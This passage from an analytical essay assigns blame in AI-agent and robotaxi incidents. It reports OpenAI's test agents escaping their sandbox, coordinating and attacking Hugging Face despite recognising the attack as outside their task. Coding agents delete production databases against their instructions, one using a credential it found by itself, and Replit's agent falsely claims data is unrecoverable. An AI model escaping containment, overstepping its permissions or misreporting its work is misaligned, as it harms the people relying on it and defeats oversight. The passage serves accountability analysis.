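| Reach | Mainly China | One service in one of 39 regions |
| Other outages | At least one more in recent months involved Amazon's AI tools | No second event affected AWS |

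The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of two regions in mainland China, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. The harm was therefore small, and the case is useful mainly because the two sides openly disagree about the cause.

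They disagree less about the facts. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Kiro may have chosen to delete it, and the role may have wrongly allowed the deletion.

### Roles, permissions and approvals

In a cloud system, a role is a named set of permissions, such as permission to read a database or delete a server. An agent usually works under the role of the engineer who started it, so it has the same permissions as that engineer. When a command arrives, the cloud system checks whether the role allows it, but not whether a person or an agent chose the command or whether the command is a good idea.

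Kiro had a second safeguard. Amazon said that by default it asks the user for authorisation before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it may take. Amazon also said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which explains why the deletion was possible but not why nobody stopped it at the approval step. Amazon has not said whether the engineer approved the command, perhaps without reading it closely, or whether the engineer or someone else had set Kiro to act without asking.

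The answer affects who is to blame. In HSE's terms, approving a command after misreading it would be a mistake, and someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests is more likely to make it out of complacency. Turning approvals off against company rules would be a violation. If the rules allowed engineers to turn them off, Amazon would be more to blame than the engineer.

### Is a permissions error an AI error?

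Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. In one sense this is right, because an engineer with that role could have typed the same command, and a narrower role would have blocked it whoever sent it. Limiting permissions is also more dependable than trusting an agent's judgement, because the limit holds whatever the agent decides. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB likewise focused on the safeguards around the software.

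But Amazon's argument is about what could happen, and fault also depends on what was likely. We can apply the substitution test to the agent instead of the operator by imagining that a competent engineer had received the same role and task. Engineers often delete and rebuild a test environment because it can be quicker than finding the fault in it. Few would do this to a service that customers were using without first checking with a colleague. If the Financial Times's sources are right, Kiro did what most engineers in its place would not have done, and its decision was a but-for cause of the outage, as was the role it had been given. In that case, "user error, not AI error" is wrong because the outage involved both.

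An agent asked to repair something can delete it without being told to, whereas an ordinary script deletes something only if somebody has written a command to do so. A role that is too broad is therefore more dangerous when given to an agent than to an experienced engineer, and a deployer that lets agents inherit roles designed for people has to account for that. Amazon would have a good answer if the engineer had asked Kiro for a rebuild, since a person given that instruction would have done the same, but nobody outside the company knows what the engineer asked for.

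They also do not know who configured the role. Amazon's phrase "user error" suggests that the engineer did, but people often use roles that someone else configured. If the engineer had widened the role to save time, that would be an active failure. If an administrator had granted it months earlier, the engineer may not have known that it permitted deletion, and the broad role would be a latent condition. The role may have included deletion because some other job needed it, or because nobody had applied the security rule of least privilege, which limits a role to the permissions its work requires. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands on live services at all, and that "AI or not" such access should require peer review. She agrees with Amazon that the weakness was not specific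 to AI, but she attributes it to how the company controlled access.

Amazon seems to have reached much the same conclusion. After the outage it made peer review mandatory for access to live services, which implies that one engineer could previously get that access without a second person checking. Amazon argued that any tool or manual action could have caused the outage. If so, the lack of a reviewer was a weakness that existed before anyone used Kiro, and the company was responsible for fixing it. The new rule does not prove that the earlier practice was negligent, any more than the reprogramming of the Ventra Ionia line after Wanda Holbrook's death proved negligence there. Amazon said that it reviews even minor incidents and learns from them. But it chose a remedy that applies to everyone with access, which would be an odd response to one person's carelessness.

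The company had also been pressing its staff to use the tool. Engadget reported that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of them to use it every week and tracked how many did. A target like this increases the number of agents working under human roles, and engineers do not reliably check what agents produce. A SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers found that 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource sells software for checking code, so it has an interest in that result, and the survey did not cover commands sent to live services. It still suggests that approving an agent's work unread is common. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

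Amazon reviews its failures through an internal process called Correction of Error, but it has not published its review of this outage. That review or Kiro's log could show what the engineer requested, what the agent did, whether it asked for approval and who had granted the role. Without either, anyone recording the outage, including compilers of incident databases, has to choose between the accounts of anonymous sources and of Amazon, which is defending a product it sells.

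### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Much more is known about the OpenAI case. In July 2026 the company was measuring how well two of its models, one an unreleased research model, could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

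OpenAI had deliberately left out safeguards that it uses in its public products. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said it did this to measure the full extent of the models' abilities, which it needs to know before it can design protections for them. It also concluded that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe. In Tempe, too, a company had a technical reason for switching off a safeguard that would probably have worked. OpenAI's reason is convincing for safeguards that make a model refuse, because a test measures little of a model's skill if the model refuses to attack anything. It is weaker for monitoring that only alerts a person, since an alert would not have lowered the models' scores.

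On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", the words the Amazon employee had used. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively, removed their protections, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and put growth ahead of safety, while assuring the public that its testing was secure. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

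### What OpenAI knew before the intrusion

The best evidence for foreseeability comes from OpenAI's own report. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others in an unintended way and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an internal service had failed, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses they had found and reported the flaw to the supplier. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

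OpenAI can fairly reply that it acted on what it had found. The agents escaped in July through a different weakness that nobody had known about. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but only "with the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight does make warnings look clearer, but a developer can foresee another escape attempt without foreseeing its exact route. By 5 July OpenAI had seen its agents get through its controls more than once, which makes its decision to restart the tests two days later the hardest to defend.

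OpenAI also reported that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the agents' messages to one another or did not grasp their significance. That helps explain the restart but is a poor defence for the company, because the law generally treats what employees learn in their work as known to their employer. Both the internal team and the responders on call had seen the activity.

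California and OpenAI disagree about how OpenAI learned of the attack. California states that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report, an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to make the connection, and they informed Hugging Face on 20 July. On either account, OpenAI's monitoring missed the intrusion while it was happening. Forlini's main takeaway in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) was that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later.

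### OpenAI's reply and the state's claims

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Evidence supports his point about other laboratories. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic searched its own records after the attack and found three cases of its agents doing the same thing. According to The Decoder, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had documented dozens more across the major companies.

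This may show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors. It does not help OpenAI on foreseeability, because a developer should expect a problem that the whole industry recognises. Fortune reported from a security conference that OpenAI's staff repeatedly said the AI had acted in a way the company "did not intend". That does not help OpenAI either, because few defendants in this kind of case intended the harm, and the question is whether they took enough care to prevent it.

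California must prove different claims from the negligence and product liability claims in earlier cases. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and created a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim requires a jury to divide fault by percentage. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties for both defendants could total $400,000, a trivial amount for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count many more violations, such as one for each customer misled, but the orders may still matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. No court had ruled on the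 allegations by early December 2026.

The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively and would continue to share information.

### What METR investigated

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the attack, which Amazon did not do for its outage. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) contains no finding about who was responsible, so in the NTSB's terms it is a factual report on the agents without a probable cause. The researchers' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness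 of its safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the researchers stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

Some of their findings still bear on fault. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. The law cannot blame the software for this, because an AI system cannot be a defendant, and the substitution test also points away from it. Of 533 agents that were already exchanging messages some hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, so replacing one agent with another would have changed nothing. The explanation has to lie in their shared training, their shared tasks and the environment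 that let them communicate, most of which OpenAI was responsible for.

OpenAI was not responsible for all of it. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had mostly received impossible tasks, an unintended flaw in a test that other researchers had designed. Forlini reported that those designers had suspected some tasks might be impossible, and that the agents behaved worst when OpenAI gave them such tasks with large amounts of time and computing power. She also noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. KQED's summary was that the models were told to hack but were not told to break into another company, which leaves open whether anyone had told them not to. An explicit prohibition would count only slightly in OpenAI's favour, since the agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

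### Why "user error" does not protect the company from outsiders

Amazon blamed a person, not its software, while OpenAI said its software had behaved in an unintended way. The difference hardly matters to an outsider who is harmed, because an employer is generally liable for the negligence of employees doing their jobs. A company that proves its engineer was careless is therefore generally still liable. In *Benavides*, Tesla did not have to pay George McGee's share of the compensation. If McGee had been a Tesla employee testing the car for work, Tesla would have been liable for both shares.

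Public authorities treated OpenAI the same way. In August 2026 a coalition of 15 states demanded that the company explain its lack of oversight, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Later that month the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI about its safeguards. California's suit likewise names the two OpenAI entities and none of the staff who let the test continue in June.

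The division of blame inside a company can still affect outsiders. Under California law, an employer generally owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent shared in the wrongdoing, for instance by approving it. What OpenAI's leaders knew in early July could therefore matter in a private lawsuit, although California is not seeking punitive damages. The division also affects which fix a company chooses. If Amazon had believed its outage was purely one engineer's error, it might have retrained that engineer and left everyone else's access unchanged.

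The "user error" explanation matters most when the user does not work for the company that built the agent. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription, and it told CRN that users "need to configure which actions Kiro can take". If a customer's engineer gave Kiro too broad a role and lost the customer's data, blaming user error would leave the customer, not Amazon, to bear the loss. But Amazon would then have to explain why it had not expected the mistake, since it has said that one of its own engineers had been working with a misconfigured role.

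## The PocketOS database deletion: one user and three suppliers

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. PocketOS had not built the agent, so, like a Kiro customer, it would be left with the loss if the deletion were explained as "user error". Its three suppliers were Cursor, the code editor that provided the agent; Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.6 the agent ran on; and Railway, the hosting company whose servers held the database.

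### The deletion and the recovery

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* on X the next day, while the data was still missing. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, came three days later from Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works with the company's developer customers. The two accounts agree on the main events.

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch (a key or password that didn't match). It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database. It needed a token, which is a password for programs, so it used one it found in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single command. The volume held PocketOS's production data, the live records its customers were using,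 and Railway's system deleted it immediately. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On Sunday he reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. Both men said Cooper's team restored the data within 30 minutes, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

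Later reports contain some errors. Leib wrongly calls Cursor a Railway product. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* states that three months of data were still missing after the recovery, but Abdelwahab says the customer had "all their data" back, and Crane also said Railway had restored it. Crane's first post, written before the recovery, mentions the three-month gap. The token belonged to PocketOS. Crane writes that he created it, and Abdelwahab says the agent found it on the user's machine.

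### Who controlled which safeguard

Crane does not say who started the agent, but PocketOS chose its tools and settings, so the company was the deployer and also belongs on the operator's side of the case. Cursor developed the agent, and Anthropic developed the model behind it. Railway ran the system that the agent damaged, and neither developed nor deployed the agent.

| | Safeguard it controlled | What it did | What it could have foreseen | What it said or changed afterwards |
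|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Which credentials the agent could reach; a separate copy of the data | Left a powerful token in a readable file; kept no recent backup elsewhere | That an agent might use any credential it found | Blamed Cursor and Railway; Crane still uses agents daily |
| Cursor | Approval before risky commands; the agent's standing instructions | Let the deletion run without approval, by Crane's account | That its limits on agents could fail, as they had before, by Crane's account | No public statement when The Deep Dive reported |
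| Anthropic | The model's training | Supplied a model that chose to delete a volume | That the model would sometimes take a destructive step nobody had requested | No public statement when The Deep Dive reported |
| Railway | Token scopes, deletion rules and its own backups | Issued a token for the whole account; deleted the volume without delay | That people and agents would delete things by mistake | Restored the data; delayed all deletions by 48 hours; promised a clearer token screen |

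All four parties could have foreseen this kind of accident. A coding agent had deleted another company's production database in July 2025, and the press had reported the Kiro outage two months before PocketOS lost its data.

### The token

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says he did not know that it could also delete volumes, and that Railway's screen for creating tokens gave no warning. He also claims that Railway's tokens cannot be narrowed. Abdelwahab says they can: a token may cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed", but concedes that the screen did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the job required.

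It is doubtful that the right scope even existed. These three scopes limit where a token works, whereas Crane needed a limit on what it could do there. To change the domains of a live service, a token presumably has to work in production, and by Crane's account such a token could also delete a production volume. Railway offers a fourth option with detailed permissions, but designed it for outside apps that log in on a user's behalf. PocketOS should still have chosen a narrower token, though that might not have saved its database. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, one user called the scope of the tokens "pretty dangerous" and another asked for scoped keys.

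PocketOS had more control over where it kept the token. Unlike Kiro, which had worked under a role that somebody had given it, Cursor's agent used a token that nobody had given it. Limiting an agent's permissions does little good if it can read files containing other credentials. Many programmers on the forum Hacker News thought PocketOS was clearly at fault, since it had left a key to its live system where the agent could read it.

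### Confirmation and backups

Railway already had the missing safeguard in another part of its product. Customers who deleted a volume from its dashboard, the web page where they manage their systems, had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used an older route through Railway's API, the interface that lets programs send it commands, where deletions took effect immediately. Railway added the delay to that route within days, so a safer design was clearly feasible.

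Abdelwahab's defence is that customers' automated scripts relied on the API to carry out their commands. That is a good reason not to stop a script and ask for confirmation, but a poor reason to delete the data immediately, because most scripts work just as well if Railway keeps the old volume for two more days. Railway could also expect agents to use its systems, since by Crane's account it had advertised a new connection for AI agents on 23 April, the day before the deletion.

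Crane wanted a person to confirm every destructive command, for example by text message. Commenters on Hacker News replied that a program cannot sensibly type "DELETE" into an API, and that an agent would answer any such prompt itself. Their objection holds for prompts the agent can answer, but Crane had asked for one it could not. The main drawback of his proposal is that it would also stop scripts that delete unwanted data overnight. Some cloud services instead let customers put a lock on important databases that must be removed before deletion, though an agent with a token that has enough permissions could remove the lock too.

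Crane's complaint about backups is stronger. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and according to Crane, Railway's documentation said that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS could have read this, but few customers would expect one command to delete both their data and its backups, since accidental deletion is one of the main reasons to keep a backup. The reasoning behind the Massachusetts rule that a warning does not excuse an easily corrected design fits this case, though the rule does not govern it.

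Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer had asked for backups. The Deep Dive credits these with the recovery. According to Abdelwahab, the old API route had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway has since delayed their deletion too. But for more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. PocketOS was lucky that Railway had a copy PocketOS did not know about. Its failure to keep a recent copy with somebody else is hard to excuse, because rental businesses could not operate without the data and a hardware fault could also have destroyed it.

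### The agent's instructions

According to Crane, Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules both forbade this sort of action. The rule the agent later cited prohibits destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user requests them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, so the rule does not literally cover a command to Railway. But a competent engineer would have understood the rule's purpose, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

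Under the substitution test, an engineer might well have deleted the wrong volume, as several Hacker News commenters pointed out. But few engineers would have used a token from an unrelated file to do it without first asking a colleague. The model's decision was therefore unusual as well as harmful, which counts against Anthropic to the extent that better training could have prevented it. Written instructions, however, only make a bad decision less likely. Crane calls them "advisory, not enforcing", and says that limits have to be built into the systems that carry out the commands. He is right, but his criticism also applies to PocketOS, which relied on such instructions and left the token where the model could find it.

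How much fault lies with Cursor depends on whether the agent was in Plan Mode, which is disputed. Cursor markets that mode as read-only until the user approves a plan. Crane said the agent was in Plan Mode in a later post, which a Hacker News commenter quoted. He also quotes Cursor's documentation as promising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands which would damage production systems. If he is right about the mode, a safeguard failed that PocketOS had good reason to trust. Cursor would also have known of the risk, since Crane says a member of its team acknowledged a "critical bug" in Plan Mode in December 2025. If PocketOS had instead allowed the agent to run commands without approval, much of that fault would move to PocketOS. Crane's long first post attacks Cursor and describes Plan Mode and its earlier bug, but surprisingly never says that his agent was using it.

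The evidence is strongest against Railway and PocketOS. Railway could have delayed the deletion, and PocketOS could have kept a recent backup with another provider. Both are ordinary measures, and either would have prevented all or most of the loss, whatever the agent did.

### What the "confession" is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain why it had deleted the volume, and he published its answer as a written confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, had not checked whether another environment shared the volume, and had violated "every principle" it was given. Crane treats this answer as proof of what went wrong.

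People's confessions are credible partly because admitting fault can harm them, whereas a model loses nothing by confessing. When a user asks a model for its reasons, it generates a plausible answer from the question and the text available to it, which may include a record of its earlier steps. It may have no other access to what produced those steps. Futurism noted that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis and so is "not wholly reliable". In 2025, another coding agent, made by Replit, confessed to "a catastrophic error in judgment" after deleting a customer's database, but also falsely claimed that the database could not be restored, TechTarget reported. The customer tried anyway and restored it.

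Some Hacker News commenters defended self-reports by pointing out that people invent reasons too. They cited the neuroscientist Roger Sperry's experiments, in which patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected confidently explained choices without knowing what had caused them. Others said that a model's explanation often matches independent evidence. Both points are fair, but they only make the agent comparable to a human witness, whose account investigators also check, as the NTSB checked Rafaela Vasquez's against her tablet's data.

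Investigators can check much of the PocketOS confession in the same way. Railway's logs would show the command, and a full record of the session would show which rules the agent had received and whether anyone had requested the deletion. The claim that the agent "guessed" is much harder to verify. A written record of the guess from before the agent acted would be better evidence, like the reasoning OpenAI's agents wrote down during the attack on Hugging Face. A commenter suggested running the model repeatedly in a fake environment, changing whatever it gave as its reason, and seeing whether it stops making the mistake. Investigators could then estimate the effect of a cause without trusting the agent's account.

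The remark about a shared volume deserves more attention than the apology. If PocketOS kept staging and production on one volume, that was a latent condition, and a person who deleted the volume during a test would have done just as much damage. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says whether the two shared a volume.

### Contracts and claims

Crane wrote on 25 April that PocketOS had contacted legal counsel. The recovery a day later removed most of the loss PocketOS could have claimed for. Leib's report of 30 April mentions no claim, and in it Cooper said Railway was working with Crane on improvements.

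If PocketOS had sued, its contracts would have mattered at least as much as anyone's fault. Suppliers of business software usually offer it "as is", exclude liability for lost data and profits, and cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer paid over some period, often a year. Under a one-year cap, a customer paying $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, even if the supplier was entirely to blame and the data was worth a hundred times as much. Contracts for AI tools often also make the customer responsible for reviewing the tool's output, which is reasonable when a person can read the code before running it, but less so when an agent writes and runs a command before anyone has seen it.

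American courts generally enforce these limits between businesses, though many will not in cases of fraud or gross negligence. PocketOS's most promising claim would therefore be that Cursor misrepresented its guardrails. Unlike the bystanders in *Benavides*, Crane says he relied on the supplier's statements himself. But Cursor said its guardrails "can stop" destructive commands, which is weaker than saying they will, and PocketOS would have to show that the statement was false or misleading.

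A claim against Anthropic would be harder still. PocketOS used the model through Cursor, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic to enforce. It would also struggle to claim for negligence or product liability, because American courts usually reject such claims when the loss is purely financial. That rule also affects the rental businesses, which had no part in choosing the agent. Their clearest claim would be under their contracts with PocketOS, which would then have to try to recover the money from its suppliers. If their liability was capped, PocketOS could end up paying for faults that were mostly the suppliers'.

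### Two similar losses

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and SaaStr says he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit supplied both the agent and the database, and used the same database for development and the live app. SaaStr asked whether it was at fault and answered that it had never imagined the two would share a database. Most users would probably have assumed they were separate too. Replit therefore held the safeguard that PocketOS and Railway had each partly controlled, while Lemkin had little protection beyond his instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not blame him. According to NDTV, Masad called the deletion "Unacceptable" and promised a refund. Fortune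 (2025) reported that Replit introduced separate databases, better recovery and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now gives each published app its own production database.

The television case may not have involved an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The edit represented many hundreds of days of work, according to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026). The broadcaster, TV4, first described a technical breakdown. It later said its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff and "not AI", according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026). TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the main problem was a failed backup.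 The raw footage survived, but the season had to be edited again and its premiere moved to 2027, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4's finding is better evidence than an anonymous claim, though it does not include what the person did. Mastiff controlled access to the server and the backup in either version, so whether an agent was involved matters less to its responsibility than the headlines suggested.

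## Cars with no driver: Cruise in San Francisco and Waymo in Austin

A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel and its passengers do not control the driving, so there is no operator in the car to blame when it goes wrong. One company often builds the driving system, owns the cars and runs the service, which makes it both developer and deployer, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Human error still matters, but it may come from another driver, a remote worker who advises the car, or managers who deal with regulators. A crash in San Francisco in 2023 and a run of traffic violations in Austin, Texas, in 2025 and 2026 involved all of these people.

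### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed Fifth Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the lane of an approaching robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and paused in the next lane. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there, throwing her back into the robotaxi's path, and fled. The robotaxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off, dragging her about 20 feet.

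Cruise (2024) submitted two outside reviews of the crash to California's utilities regulator, which licenses robotaxi services. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told the authorities, and the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph without braking; robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
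| 0.8 before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| 0.25 before | Robotaxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 after | Robotaxi stops briefly, then pulls away |
| 5.8 after | Software registers a mismatch in the wheels' rotation and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 after | Robotaxi comes to rest |

The software never recognised that a person was under the car. It stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who received reports of accidents, but nobody there could realistically have understood the situation and intervened within nine seconds.

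### Who was at fault for her injuries

The police found the Nissan's driver "most at fault" and cited the driver for failing to yield and for leaving the scene. They also cited the pedestrian. The Nissan was a but-for cause of everything that followed, since the robotaxi would otherwise have driven past the pedestrian. But as in *Benavides*, one driver's serious fault does not rule out a defect in another party's product. The robotaxi's two actions also need separate judgements.

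Exponent largely clears Cruise over the first impact. It concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, and that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. The second conclusion is open to doubt. By Exponent's timings, the robotaxi was about 77 feet from the point of impact when the Nissan struck her. It needed about 23 feet to stop at the rate it later braked, so it had roughly two seconds to start braking. Instead it sped up slightly, to 19.1 mph. Exponent does list the software's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor. A surprised human could easily take those two seconds to react, so comparing the robotaxi with a human driver favours Cruise more than asking whether the car could physically have stopped in time.

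Cruise has no comparable defence for the dragging. After a collision, its software chose between stopping immediately and pulling over, based partly on where the car was hit. Cruise said in its recall report that the software could choose wrongly when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used by the collision system detected only the woman's raised leg. The software located her at the side of the car, recorded a side impact and started to pull over.

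A second error, in Cruise's digital map, made this worse. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. Exponent writes that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. The substitution test therefore gives opposite results for the collision and the dragging, since a competent driver might well have hit her but would not have dragged her.

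A California jury would have had to assign each party a percentage of the fault. Under state law, each defendant can owe all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. Because the Nissan driver was missing, Cruise might have had to pay all the victim's medical costs, while she lost the driver's share of the pain and suffering damages. No jury decided, because Cruise settled with her in 2024, for between $8 million and $12 million according to Fortune.

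### What Cruise told the authorities

Early news reports blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident and did not mention the Nissan, so Cruise's leaders set out to correct them. During the night the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, made a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman. His head of government affairs wanted to show it to regulators first, to "establish clear fault of human driver". Cruise apparently never used that clip, but the video it showed journalists ended just before its own car hit her.

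By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some who briefed officials that day. Quinn Emanuel found that in those meetings, Cruise employees played or tried to play the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

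Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them. Cruise had commissioned the review, and the lawyers did not interview the regulators. Some evidence favors Cruise, which sent the full video to NHTSA within hours of their meeting and discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police and fire departments. But a bad connection cannot explain why Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA, filed under the federal rules on reporting automated vehicle crashes, left out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

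| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000, with prosecution deferred |

The three payments total about $2.1 million, and all were for what Cruise had failed to disclose, not for the collision or the dragging. The suspension, which the DMV based on both safety and misleading information, cost the company far more. Koopman (2024), a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, reports that Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24%. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

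Part of the problem was that Cruise's account of the Nissan driver was true. Footage of Rafaela Vasquez looking down had drawn attention away from Uber's decisions in Tempe. In San Francisco, the person who could be blamed was a stranger in another car, and Cruise itself chose which part of the footage to emphasise.

### Waymo's school bus recall

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until it has finished. From September 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

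Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, so a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes registered that it was blocking the bus and moved out of its way. The older feature was a latent condition that had done no harm of this kind before the release. Nobody had skipped a safeguard, and no operator was involved.

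Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 driving systems and reported no collisions. NHTSA had meanwhile opened an investigation after a media report of a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*.

Austin's school district did not want to rely on the update. It counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children usually got on and off buses, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to the company (Topka, 2025). Waymo declined, saying its software fixes were sufficient, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

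Waymo's cars passed more Austin school buses in January 2026, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported another case on 25 March. On 9 November NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, which now covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

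The original fault is easier to excuse than Waymo's refusal to adopt the precaution the district proposed. Interactions between software features are hard to foresee, and Waymo corrected this one within weeks of finding it. By late November, however, Waymo knew that its cars could fail around children. The precaution would have worked even if the software update did not, and it would have required Waymo to give up a few hours of service on school days.

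### Remote assistance and remote driving

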